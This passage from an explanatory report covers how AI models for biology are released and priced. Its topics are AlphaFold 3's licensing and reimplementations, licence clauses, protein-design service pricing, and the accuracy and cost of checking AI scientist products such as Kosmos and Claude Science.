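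Universities have to pass these conditions on to their staff. Boston University installed the program on its shared computers but tells each user to request a personal copy of the weights, and its support staff cannot intervene if Google refuses. In *AlphaFold 3*, Monash University describes the same practice and recommends legal advice for any project that has, or may have, commercial interests. That is sensible because Google also excludes research on behalf of a company, so a university chemist with a project funded by a drug company might well not qualify.

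The licence for AlphaFold 3's code has changed since the release. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3 ushering in a new era* reported a Creative Commons licence, and the application form still names a non-commercial one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the code, now gives the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A company should rely on the licence file in the version it downloads, and keep a copy.

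Isomorphic gives up little by opening the code to companies, because the package contains only the inference code and Google will not give companies the weights. A drug company that wants to use the code has to write its own training software and train a model first.

### How long the lead lasted

Anyone who wanted to rebuild AlphaFold 3 could follow the method in the pseudocode and get much of the training data from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of measured structures that companies may also use. They still had to do the engineering and supply the computing power.

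Five groups have published substantial reimplementations. The accuracy claims in the table come from the developers' own reports, and the months are counted from the *Nature* paper of 8 May 2024.

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after the paper | Licence | Accuracy the developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Under 4 | Non-commercial | Comparable to AlphaFold 3 for proteins, nucleic acids and conventional ligands |
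| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial download at first, later Apache 2.0 | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT | Similar to AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Paper in January 2025 | 8 | Apache 2.0 | Presented as a full reproduction |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium | Preview in October 2025 | Nearly 18 | Apache 2.0 | Close to AlphaFold 3 in its second preview |

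PoseBusters counts a prediction as successful when it places the ligand within 2 ångströms, on average, of its measured position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical chemical bond is a little under 2 ångströms long. A difference of one percentage point on a few hundred structures is too small to show that Chai-1 is better, but the result does show that a start-up caught up on this test within four months. The papers are not enough to rank all five models, because the teams chose different test sets and numbers of attempts for each structure.

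Whether a model counts as an equivalent also depends on who wants to use it. Academics could run HelixFold3 on a laboratory computer within four months of AlphaFold 3's publication. For companies, licences mattered more than release dates. In *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*, Kasianov described Chai-1 in November 2024 as carrying restrictions similar to AlphaFold 3's. The one unrestricted version he found, from Ligo Biosciences, had only some of AlphaFold 3's capabilities. Boltz-1 came out later that month with code, weights and training data that companies could use freely. Keeping AlphaFold 3 closed therefore left drug companies without a downloadable equivalent for about six months.

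Kasianov also expected OpenFold3 by the end of 2024, but the first preview came ten months later. The delay was partly because the group wanted to publish everything needed to retrain the model, which is more work than publishing a finished one. AlQuraishi told GEN that a version outsiders could train would let them adapt it, possibly with private data. This is valuable to drug companies, which own many unpublished structures. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, is an executive at the drug developer Psivant Therapeutics, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

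OpenFold's *of3p2 technical report* describes the second preview, which includes weights, training code and all the datasets. The team calls it the only reproduction that others can train from scratch and that comes near AlphaFold 3's accuracy. That claim is debatable, because the makers of Boltz-1 also published their training code and data. The team claims only to be near AlphaFold 3, and its goal is still to match it on every type of molecule. A year and a half after the AlphaFold 3 paper, this careful academic group was still working to close the remaining gap.

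Isomorphic may not have lost much when others caught up. In May 2024 it was already using AlphaFold 3 together with unpublished models. Its later drug design engine, IsoDDE, remains proprietary, so competitors have no detailed description of the method to follow, as they did with AlphaFold 3. A developer that publishes its method and trains mostly on public data should expect a lead of months. To keep a longer lead, it has to withhold the method, as Isomorphic now does, or train on data that nobody else has.

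### Four clauses that keep a downloadable model closed

Most researchers who download a model never read its licence, but the licence often determines whether a company can use the model. The answer usually depends on four kinds of clause.

The best-known licence restriction is the ban on commercial use. Google forbids the use of AlphaFold 3's weights or predictions "in connection with any commercial activities, including research on behalf of commercial organizations". EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, which covers the small open version of its protein model ESM3, also rules out drug discovery at every stage, even by a university. This includes identifying a target, the molecule in the body that a drug should act on. A non-profit group working on a malaria drug without a commercial partner could apply for AlphaFold 3's weights, but it could not use ESM3's open model for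 the same project. EvolutionaryScale also excludes supplying a model's outputs as a service from non-commercial use, so a university facility that ran ESM3 for other laboratories could breach the licence even if it made no profit.

Developers also forbid users to train rival models on the outputs. Training one model on the predictions of another, called distillation, is an inexpensive way to copy what the first model has learned. Google bars the use of AlphaFold 3's predictions to train similar structure predictors. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover Google DeepMind's later model for predicting the effects of changes in DNA, more broadly forbid training any machine learning model on the outputs unless the terms expressly allow it. EvolutionaryScale lets users train ESM3 on its own outputs, but forbids using them to train other language models or structure predictors.

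This ban did not stop anyone from rebuilding AlphaFold 3, because the public archive and AlphaFold 2's predictions supplied enough training data. It is more of a nuisance to scientists who share results, since anyone who publishes AlphaFold 3 predictions has to attach a notice that Google's terms still apply to them. CAMEO, a service that continuously compares structure predictors, carries such a notice in its *Terms and Conditions*. A researcher who assembles a training set from published structures has to look for these notices and remove the affected predictions.

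Limits on redistribution determine whether a developer knows who has its model. Google lets people use the weights only "if received directly from Google", and they may share copies only inside their own organisation. EvolutionaryScale lets non-commercial users pass on ESM3's open model, even in modified form, if they include the licence and do not give the model to companies. Google therefore has a list of users and can turn away new applicants. EvolutionaryScale's rule makes it easier for scientists to publish improved versions for colleagues to try, which Google's rule prevents.

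The last clause concerns who owns the results. InstaDeep, an AI company that makes biological models, states in its open model licence that "the Licenced Models and any Outputs remain the exclusive property of InstaDeep". Users may publish, share and adapt the outputs for non-commercial purposes. If a scientist designs a useful protein with such a model, the developer may have a claim to it, which would make the protein difficult to license to a drug company. Google's summary of its conditions for AlphaFold 3 contains no such claim, but a company still cannot use the predictions, so the commercial effect is similar. The difference in ownership terms matters more to a university that wants to patent a discovery.

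The MIT licence, which covers Boltz-1, contains none of these restrictions. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice, and it has no terms covering outputs. A drug company can train Boltz-1 further on its own data, keep the improved version secret and sell the drugs it finds.

A permissive licence covers only the copy that a person downloads. Benchling, which sells laboratory software, sets separate conditions in its *Third-Party Model Terms* for some of the outside models on its platform. A buyer who uses an open model on someone else's platform should therefore check the platform's terms as well.

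Developers can also change the terms of use after release. Google first offered AlphaFold 2's weights for non-commercial use only and later allowed companies to use them. EvolutionaryScale's agreement lets the company amend the terms and transfer the agreement to another owner without asking users. This matters to anyone still using ESM3's open model because most of the company's team has moved to Biohub.

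### A small open model beside a larger hosted one

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in several sizes, so it could open one version and keep another closed. It published the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters (individual weights), under the licence described above. It kept the largest, with 98 billion, on its own servers and sold access to it. As a precaution, it also removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the open version's training data, which it could do without weakening the model it sold.

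Releasing a small model and charging for a larger one appeals to a company that wants both academic users and paying customers. Academics' papers advertise the larger model, and a good small model shows that the developer's method works. The developer keeps control of its most expensive product and doesn't pay for free users' computing, because they run the small model themselves.

ESM3's licence limited the open model's value as advertising for the paid one. Drug companies, the customers most likely to pay, could not use the open model even to see whether it helped with one of their own targets. They had to start with the hosted service. A short trial licence would have let companies test the open model privately before paying for the larger one, with little risk to sales.

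A developer that releases a small model and charges for a larger one will find it hard to judge how much better the larger one should be. If the small model is nearly as good, few customers will pay for the large one. If it is much worse, researchers will ignore it or judge the whole family by it. Competitors can also narrow the gap by releasing a model of intermediate quality. Biohub's free 2026 models, from the same team as ESM3, allow commercial use, so a drug company now has little reason to accept ESM3's restrictions.

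A split can also make published results hard to reproduce. If a paper uses the 98-billion-parameter model and readers can download only the 1.4-billion-parameter one, they can't tell whether a failed replication is due to a flaw in the original work or to the smaller model. Authors who use a hosted model should report its exact size and version, and a journal could ask them to repeat the main analysis with the open model.

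Google DeepMind split access to AlphaFold 3 in another way. The server runs the same model as the released weights but accepts only listed ligands, while an academic who holds the weights can try any ligand. This works when the developer can recognise the valuable use from what the user types in, and a new drug candidate is easy to recognise because it isn't on the list. A protein language model has no such obvious dividing line, because a request to improve an enzyme looks much the same from a student as from a drug company.

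### Matching the release to the developer

Publishing nothing gives the longest lead over competitors and suits a company that earns its money from drugs, but the company has to convince partners and investors without independent tests. A drug company considering a partnership can ask for a trial on its own unpublished structures, which is better evidence than any benchmark the seller has chosen.

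Publishing a paper with pseudocode brings scientific credit and has no running costs. It was an awkward choice for AlphaFold 3 because it gave competitors instructions for rebuilding the model but gave most scientists very little they could use. A developer that wants credit for a journal paper should assume that competitors will use the method, and consider whether withholding the code gains anything beyond a few months' lead.

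A web server suits bench scientists, but the developer pays for every free prediction, which is one reason for quotas. Servers don't meet the needs of the users who do the most to improve a tool, such as method developers who need thousands of predictions or want to see how the model produces them. AlQuraishi told GEN that researchers had learned a lot from studying where AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed, and that they could not do the same with AlphaFold 3 until they had the weights or a reproduction.

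Releasing code without weights lets specialists judge the method, but they have to train a model before they can check the published results. This can suit a developer with a real safety concern about the finished model, as with AlphaMissense, but the developer should state the concern, because readers will otherwise assume the reason is money.

Releasing weights on request serves academic science well if the developer answers quickly and applies clear rules. It works poorly for people who are not clearly academic or commercial, such as a hospital with a commercial arm or a professor with a small company. A week after OpenFold3's preview, Drug Discovery Online (2025) complained that most models in drug discovery were still proprietary, and warned of problems with reproducibility, trust and regulation.

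Open weights under a permissive licence spread a tool fastest. They suit developers with no income from the model to protect, such as the MIT researchers behind Boltz-1. However, a competitor with more computing power could build a better product on the work and give nothing back. A developer that might later want to sell the model should decide whether to accept that risk before the first release.

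Google DeepMind could have avoided most of the argument by giving academics the AlphaFold 3 weights in May 2024. Isomorphic competes with drug companies, so excluding those companies, as the terms still do, would have been enough to protect it. Google DeepMind lost a good deal of goodwill because of the six-month delay, and several groups used the time to build free replacements.

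## Pricing a design tool

The estimate that subscriptions from 500 research teams would support 19 employees assumes that each team pays $972 a month, the price of the middle paid plan of Amazon's design service, Amazon Bio Discovery. Other companies charge by the amino acid, the user or the project, or take a share of the eventual drug. Most designs fail, and each way of charging splits the cost of failure differently between seller and customer. Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* describes a contest, run by Adaptyv Bio, to design binders for a protein on the surface of the Nipah virus. Adaptyv Bio screened more than 10,000 designs, and fewer than 10% succeeded. Only 1% of the designs from the model BoltzGen did, although it has done well on other targets.

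### Units of sale and the cost of failure

The smallest unit of pricing is the token, the piece of text that a language model processes. In a protein language model, a token is roughly one amino acid. *Introducing Ginkgo's Model API*, an undated launch post from Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers microbes and proteins, gave an introductory price of about $0.18 per million tokens. That would pay for predictions on roughly 2,000 proteins of 500 amino acids each. Customers pay for every token even if the results are useless, but a run of that size costs very little.

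A price per design, or per experiment, is easier for a biologist to budget, but the customer still bears the risk that a design will fail. In a demonstration by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 3 of 100 BoltzGen designs passed the software's own quality filters (*Accelerate protein design with BoltzGen on Amazon SageMaker AI*). A customer paying by the design would have paid for all 100. Sellers usually cover only their own technical faults. Amazon Bio Discovery, for example, does not charge for an experiment that fails because of a system error.

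Some companies charge a fee per seat, meaning for each person with an account. The fee doesn't depend on how many binders the user finds, and the seller loses money if the user's computing costs more than the fee. Sellers therefore tend to add a charge for usage. Boltz, whose team developed BoltzGen, lists both seats and on-demand usage on its invoices, according to Boltz's *Billing*. AI agents make seats a poor measure of use, because an agent can submit thousands of runs from one person's account.

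Cradle sells protein design software. Its *A modern software license* describes an annual licence for each active project, with computing and unlimited users included. If the first round of designs fails, the customer can run another at no extra software charge, so Cradle pays for the computing used for failed designs. The customer pays for the laboratory work and loses the year's fee if the project fails. Cradle takes no royalties or milestone payments, and customers own their sequences.

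Milestone payments and royalties move the most risk to the seller. In January 2022, BioWorld reported a deal in which Amgen paid Generate Biomedicines $50 million upfront and could pay more than $1.9 billion in total, plus royalties on any products. The upfront payment was less than 3% of that total. If the designs fail, Generate keeps the $50 million and receives little else. The price covers much more than software, since Generate also does laboratory work.

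### Amazon Bio Discovery

AWS's *Amazon Bio Discovery Pricing* measures use in experiment units. The number of units an experiment uses depends on the number of candidates requested, the length of their sequences and the models selected. In AWS's example, a pipeline of five models that produces 50 designs for one target uses one unit. A quick test of one model with five designs uses 0.1 units. The customer sees an estimate before starting.

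The Starter plan costs $360 a month and includes 5 units. Pro costs $972 and includes 15, and Pro+ costs $4,284 and includes 70. Customers can buy more units at their plan's rate, which is $72.00 on Starter, $64.80 on Pro and $61.20 on Pro+. Individual academics get 5 units a month free for non-commercial work, and new customers get 5 units free in their first month.

If a unit yields 50 designs, each design costs $1.44 on Starter ($72 ÷ 50), and about $1.30 on Pro and $1.22 on Pro+. Larger experiments can be cheaper per design. AWS estimates that a screen of hundreds of candidates uses about 2 units or more. At exactly 2 units, a 200-candidate screen would cost 72 cents per candidate on Starter.

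Extra units cost the same as included ones, so the larger plans amount to discounts of 10% and 15% off Starter's rate in return for a higher minimum payment. The table shows the monthly bill at different levels of use.

| Units used in a month | Starter | Pro | Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $360 | $972 | $4,284 |
| 10 | $720 | $972 | $4,284 |
| 15 | $1,080 | $972 | $4,284 |
| 20 | $1,440 | $1,296 | $4,284 |
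| 60 | $4,320 | $3,888 | $4,284 |
| 70 | $5,040 | $4,536 | $4,284 |

Pro becomes cheaper than Starter above 13.5 units a month (972 ÷ 72), or about 675 designs. Pro+ becomes cheaper than Pro above about 66 units (4,284 ÷ 64.80). Pro+ is therefore the cheapest plan only for a team that uses almost its whole allowance. AWS invites teams that need more than 70 units to ask its sales staff about other prices.

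Unused units expire at the end of the month, so a team's cost depends on how steady its use is as well as on its average use. A team that needs 27 units one month and none the next averages 13.5 a month, and over the two months it would pay $2,304 on Starter or $2,721.60 on Pro. AWS lets customers upgrade immediately and downgrade from the next billing cycle, so this team should start on Starter and upgrade only for its busy months.

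The plans include any number of users, which suits a company where one specialist runs designs for many bench scientists. AWS bills laboratory testing separately and does not list its price on the same page. Naughton gives a price of $119 to $215 per design at Adaptyv Bio, depending on how many a customer submits, though he also estimates about $12,000 for 50 designs, or about $240 each. At $150 a test, a Starter customer who designs 50 proteins and tests the best ten pays $72 to Amazon and $1,500 to the laboratory.

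Some customers may be getting a 50% early-access discount until 15 October 2026, according to one user's private notes, STRC Wiki's *Amazon BioDiscovery and AWS HealthOmics*. AWS's price page does not list the discount, so a buyer should confirm it before relying on it.

### What other companies charge

Boltz sells access to its models through an API. It bills by the computing each run uses and estimates the price beforehand. Boltz's *Costs* gives a sample estimate of half a cent for each small molecule the software designs. Screening existing molecules costs more. *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’* (Buntz, 2026) describes having an AI agent use the API to screen eight compounds against a cancer target. The agent quoted $0.025 per molecule, or $0.20 in total, and asked for approval before spending. The final bill was about $0.10 because Boltz charges only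 for the compounds it scores, and its recommended filters had discarded the others.

Several of the discarded compounds were among the most drug-like in the set. The customer paid nothing for them but also got no scores, and losing a promising molecule this way could cost a project far more than 2.5 cents. A customer should check what a filter removes before counting it as a saving.

An agent that runs without supervision could also spend a lot by mistake. Boltz lets customers set a spending limit on each workspace, and it offers a free test mode that returns artificial results, so programmers can use it while building their software. Any seller that expects agents to use its tool should offer both.

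Latent Labs, a company that designs antibodies and other binders with AI, opened its design agent Latent-Y to approved researchers in July 2026. Applicants state their affiliation and what they plan to do. Approved researchers can use the agent free up to a daily quota and buy credits for larger campaigns, according to *Latent Labs Launches Latent-Y to Researchers Worldwide*, a syndicated announcement on Barchart. Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, puts the quota at 250 designs a day. An academic on Amazon's free plan gets about 250 designs a month, if a unit yields 50 designs. A campaign of 50,000 designs, the size Naughton recommends for a full run, would still take 200 days on Latent Labs' free quota.

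Neither Barchart nor Radical Ventures gives a price for the extra credits. Latent Labs directs companies to an enterprise tier and an email address, and offers its Latent-X2 model on request and through commercial partnerships. Cradle does not publish a price for its project licences either. A seller that negotiates each contract can charge a large drug company more than a small biotechnology firm, and can hide its prices from competitors. When prices are unpublished, a small firm needs a sales call to find out whether it can afford the tool.

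Published prices are also hard to compare because each seller defines its own unit, and a Neurosnap credit buys a different amount of computing than an Amazon experiment unit. Neurosnap's *One platform for computational science* lists credits at $1 each, or $13.99 a month for 14. The monthly plan saves only one cent on the credits, so subscribers mainly gain higher priority and the ability to run more jobs at once. The simplest way to compare the two services is to run the same small job on both, with the same target and number of designs, and see what each one charges.

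### How open models limit prices

Boltz's open models are under the MIT licence, so any company can host them and charge for the service. Ginkgo Bioworks charges $0.01 per request, plus $0.00025 per amino acid and $0.0025 per ligand, according to its *Structure prediction with Boltz*. Predicting the structure of a 500-amino-acid protein therefore costs 13.5 cents. If Ginkgo charged a dollar, its customers could move to another host with the same model or run it themselves.

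A published run time and a published cloud price give an estimate of what it costs to run Boltz. Goddard (2025) reports in *Setting up a Boltz Structure Prediction Server with RunPod* that Boltz can predict a 500-amino-acid structure in about a minute on an Nvidia 4090 graphics processor. AWS estimates that a two-hour BoltzGen job on a rented machine with a basic processor costs about $1.50, or 75 cents an hour. At that rate, a minute costs 1.25 cents. The basic processor is slower than a 4090, and if the prediction takes four times as long on it, the cost is 5 cents.

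That estimate leaves out the machine's startup and idle time and the labor of setting it up. It is still well below Ginkgo's price. Loka, which installs such systems for drug companies, advertises 100 runs of Boltz-2 on AWS for $10, or 10 cents each, but does not give the size of the molecules. Boltz's chief executive, Gabriele Corso, said its API costs no more than running the models oneself. That is plausible, since 2.5 cents per molecule falls within the range of 1.25 to 5 cents.

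Estimates for complete design campaigns are less reliable. AWS also reports that 1,000 samples take about 375 hours on a machine with four processors, but doesn't say what a sample is. If a sample is one design, each would take 1.5 hours of processor time and cost more than a dollar even at the basic rate. Naughton's figures are far lower. He used Ariax, a website that runs BoltzGen and charges for processor time, where 100 designs against the Nipah protein cost about $10 and 50,000 would cost $3,000 to $6,000. A buyer planning a large campaign should pay for a test of 100 designs and scale up from the bill.

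Ariax costs about 10 cents a design, roughly one-fourteenth the price of Amazon's Starter plan, although the two services run different steps. Amazon can still find customers because it sells more than the model. AWS describes a choice of more than 40 models, agents that help to select them, and contract laboratories that send test results back into the software. A year of Amazon's Pro plan costs $11,664 and includes 180 units, or about 9,000 designs, which would cost about $900 on Ariax. The difference of nearly $10,800 is less than the cost of two weeks' work by an employee who costs $300,000 a year, so Amazon's service is good value for a team that would otherwise spend two weeks or more of that employee's time on software.

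Heavy users get less from this convenience. At the example rate of 50 designs per unit, a 50,000-design campaign would use 1,000 units and cost $61,200 at the Pro+ rate. Amazon would presumably negotiate, but a company with that much work could hire someone to run the open model for a few months and still save money. Sellers of hosted design tools are likely to lose their largest customers first unless they offer those customers much lower prices.

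A developer can charge more for a closed model if more of its designs work. Boltz claims that BoltzProt-1, its newer protein design pipeline, nearly tripled BoltzGen's hit rate for nanobodies across ten targets, mainly by ranking candidates better. Suppose one in 20 designs from an open model binds its target, compared with three in 20 from a closed model. At $150 a test, the laboratory cost of each binder falls from $3,000 to $1,000 with the closed model. A buyer who believed those figures could pay up to $2,000 more per binder for it without losing money. This is far more than any of the listed computing prices, so a developer with a better model should advertise its hit rate rather than its price per design.

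Buyers are hard to convince because Boltz produced the figures itself, and hit rates vary so much between targets that an average over ten may not predict the result on the next one. Tamarind Bio's *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1, and the Boltz API are live on Tamarind* treats the results as claims that still need independent testing, and suggests that customers compare the new pipelines with open tools on their own targets. Tamarind hosts both, so customers can do this without signing up with another supplier.

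## Selling an AI scientist

A laboratory can test whether a designed protein binds its target for a couple of hundred dollars. An AI scientist produces written conclusions that take an expert hours to check, so its listed price is a poor guide to the full cost of using it. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, is the best example because the company has published Kosmos's prices, a study of its errors and a fairly frank list of its faults.

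### What a Kosmos customer buys

The version of Kosmos that Edison launched in November 2025 accepted datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes and worked in cycles. In each cycle it ran up to ten tasks in parallel, using one agent to write and run analysis code and another to search and read papers. It stored summaries of the results in a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model, and used that record to choose the next cycle's tasks.

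The shared record let Kosmos run for much longer than earlier research agents, which lost coherence after a limited number of steps. An average run included 166 analysis tasks, with about 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature tasks, covering about 1,500 papers. Each run ended with three or four reports, each presenting the evidence for one discovery. The citations lead to papers or to notebooks, which are files that hold code together with its results. Edison Scientific's *FAQ* gives an expected wait of 12 to 48 hours, compared with 12 hours in the technical report.

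One run concerned the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Researchers gave Kosmos measurements of gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why neurons there are vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos found that a gene called Atp10a was more active in these neurons than in similar ones elsewhere, and that its activity fell with age. It then checked whether related genes made up for the loss, and found that nine of them also declined. These genes help to keep a particular fat molecule off the cell's outer surface, where it signals immune cells to remove the cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose this protection and that the brain's immune cells then attack them.

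The researchers found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in a second set of mouse data, and a comparable trend in human brain tissue. Edison was still testing the idea in the laboratory when it launched the product. For $200, the customer got a useful hypothesis with statistical support, but it was a long way from a treatment.

### How often the reports are right

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or reading confirmed it, and as refuted if they got a different result. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported.

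The experts supported 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results. The published percentages match 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 statements in the last group, its true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Even 77% would be worrying, because the interpretation is usually what the customer wanted.

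In another published run, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. It was investigating how a genetic variant lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes, and proposed that the variant acts through a regulatory protein called ATF3. It checked five nearby genes against several databases of the genes that regulatory proteins control, looking for matches with any of 12 candidate proteins. ATF3 had a p-value of 0.042 in one database, based on two genes, and 0.31 in another. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. With so many comparisons, one value just below the usual cutoff of 0.05 could easily be luck, unless Kosmos had corrected for the number of tests. Its report still described a "plausible protective pathway" involving ATF3. Researchers later found separate evidence for one of the five genes, so the run had some value, but it took people with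 the right training to tell which findings were doubtful.

The study probably overstates the product's accuracy a little. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or added information and asked again, whereas paying customers have to work with the original wording. The technical report describes the evaluators as independent, but its list of contributions credits ten co-authors, including Michaela Hinks of Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The list does not separate the accuracy study from the other evaluations, so it is unclear how many of the ten judged the 102 statements.

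Edison acknowledges in the technical report that Kosmos makes claims that are too strong, invents unusual metrics that are hard to interpret, and confuses statistically significant results with important ones. Its findings can change with how the objective is worded or how the data is prepared, and two runs on the same question may give different results. Rodriques and Hinks, who announced the product for Edison, wrote that it "often goes down rabbit holes" and that the company often runs it several times on the same objective to sample different lines of inquiry.

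They also warned that longer runs are more likely to go astray, although the technical report claims that valuable findings increase in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 that the team tested. In one published case, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles, preferred the account it had given after eight, rewrote the titles and summaries by hand, and had it produce the final report from those. Someone buying a single run would have to know the subject well enough to do the same.

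### What it costs to check a report

If a scientist's time costs $100 an hour and each claim takes half an hour to check, checking a typical Kosmos discovery report, which makes 25 claims, would take 12.5 hours and cost $1,250. That is more than six times the $200 price of a run. A run that produces three or four such reports would cost $3,750 to $5,000 to check in full.

The technical report's own assumptions lead to a similar figure. Each discovery draws on eight or nine agent tasks, and the team estimated that a person needs two hours for one data analysis. If all the tasks were analyses, repeating them would take 16 to 18 hours and cost $1,600 to $1,800. At the measured accuracy, someone checking the 25 claims should expect to find about five that are wrong.

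These errors matter more when a conclusion requires several claims to be true. If it depends on three data analyses and one fact from the literature, and the errors are independent, all four are correct only about half the time (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 = 0.51). A sensible buyer would therefore read all the reports, choose the most promising conclusion and check only the claims it depends on. Checking five claims would cost $250.

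Skipping the checks can cost more than it saves if a laboratory experiment comes next. If the experiment costs $20,000, a $1,250 check is worth doing whenever it has more than a one in 16 chance of preventing a pointless experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can generate large numbers of candidates because checking each one costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question. A company that sells more hypotheses per dollar may therefore not save its customers money.

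Edison runs Kosmos several times on the same question, which costs little compared with checking the results. Three runs cost $600 at the launch price. A finding that appears in all three is somewhat more credible, but the same system can repeat a mistake on the same data. Spending the money on a second dataset, as the researchers did for the ageing neurons, is safer.

Edison weighs these costs against a large estimated saving in time. Seven scientists who had tried Kosmos estimated that the work in a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. The company's own estimate was 707 hours, or about 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes to read each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses. Rodriques and Hinks admitted that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". As further support, they said that the findings Kosmos reproduced had originally taken people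 about four months each.

The 4.1 months measures how much work Kosmos did, which is more than it saves. A scientist who knew the field would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question, and the total also includes time Kosmos spent on unproductive leads. Still, a run that saves even one month, or about 170 hours, saves far more than the 12.5 hours spent checking it. But a run saves nothing if none of its three or four reports is worth following up, and the customer can't know that in advance.

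### How Kosmos's price has changed

At launch, Edison charged $200 per run (200 credits at $1 each). Rodriques and Hinks described the price as "heavily discounted" and compared the product to a reagent kit, something a laboratory buys for an important experiment. As with a reagent kit, the customer pays whether or not the experiment produces a useful result.

The $200 monthly subscription was cheaper per run. A run cost about $62 if the customer used all 650 credits. But the credits covered only three complete runs, at about $67 each, and the other 50 expired at the end of the month, according to an earlier price page from Edison Scientific. A customer who needed only one run a month still paid $200. Edison also has cheaper agents for smaller tasks, such as a literature search or the analysis of one dataset, which cost one to five credits per task, according to Edison Scientific's *Agents*.

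In May 2026 Edison ended its free monthly credits for academics and students. It also stopped selling the $200 subscription, as Rodriques and White had warned it might. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) announced that a single grant of 2,000 credits would replace the monthly ones, enough for ten runs and about three months of the old allowance. He promised a new free tier for academics within a few months. Edison's FAQ describes a smaller offer of 10 credits a month and a one-time bonus of 650 that expires after 30 days, so academics should check the current terms before planning a project around free runs.

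Edison still lists the old version, now called Kosmos Legacy, at 200 credits a run, but Rodriques said it would remain available only for a limited time. Researchers have to apply for access to the new version. The Rundown AI's *Kosmos at a glance*, an undated independent overview, reports that Edison has not published new subscription prices. The $200 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what Kosmos costs today.

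The old version took a single prompt and worked alone for a long time, whatever the question. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked whether one can take two Claritin tablets in a day, the old version built a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version discusses its approach with the user, accepts corrections while it works and can send updates by email days later. Edison may have dropped its price per run partly because such pricing makes little sense for a system that a research group talks to all week.

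The accuracy study tested the old version of Kosmos. Working interactively might reduce wasted analyses, since a scientist can stop one early, but it makes the result depend more on the scientist. A company considering the new version should ask Edison for a new accuracy study, or run its own on a few questions that its staff have already answered.

### Claude Science and Google's Co-Scientist

Anthropic entered the same market on 30 June 2026 with the beta release of Claude Science, an application that uses its existing Claude language models. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections. The agent can write and run code on the laboratory's own computers, and it saves each figure with the code that produced it. The user can start other agents for particular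 jobs, and a reviewer agent checks for wrong citations, untraceable numbers and figures that do not match their code.

The application comes with a paid Claude plan, so customers can use it up to the plan's limits without paying for each run. This suits people who want help with many small tasks, while Kosmos in its original form suited someone with a large dataset and one open question.

Scientists can also get the subscription itself cheaply. Anthropic has opened 10,000 places for scientists for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, has to pass verification and can then add the rest of the team, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. A group of six with two premium seats would pay $360 for the year. Anthropic also offered to support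 up to 50 projects from September to December 2026 with up to $30,000 in credits.

These offers are generous but, like Edison's free credits, may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) called the product a revenue bet ahead of a planned stock market listing. A laboratory that builds its analyses around the application should find out what the seats will cost after the first 12 months.

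The reviewer agent is meant to reduce the work of checking the AI's output. *The Claude Science product guide* reports that 79% of the researchers Anthropic interviewed named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI. An automatic reviewer should be good at finding citations that don't lead to a source and numbers that don't appear in any file. It is less likely to notice that the analysis answers the wrong question, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many errors the reviewer misses.

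The early users of Claude Science whom Anthropic describes still rely on people to check its work. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that it did some of his group's genetic analyses in roughly a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute used it to produce about ten literature reviews, many of them over 100 pages, which is a lot for experts to read. One review could previously take his team up to two years. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and the team is now working with experts in each field to improve those agents.

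Google's Co-Scientist helps at an earlier stage, when a researcher is still deciding what to test. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) presents it as a partner for developing new hypotheses in the life sciences and other fields. *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) explains that some of its agents propose ideas, which the system then debates, with one agent acting as a peer reviewer. To check a hypothesis, a user first has to find out whether somebody has already tested it, which may take an afternoon, and then usually has to run an experiment, because rerunning code can't check it. Before using Co-Scientist, a laboratory should ask Google what it costs and whether the company keeps the unpublished ideas that researchers type in.

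### Why these products are sold as services

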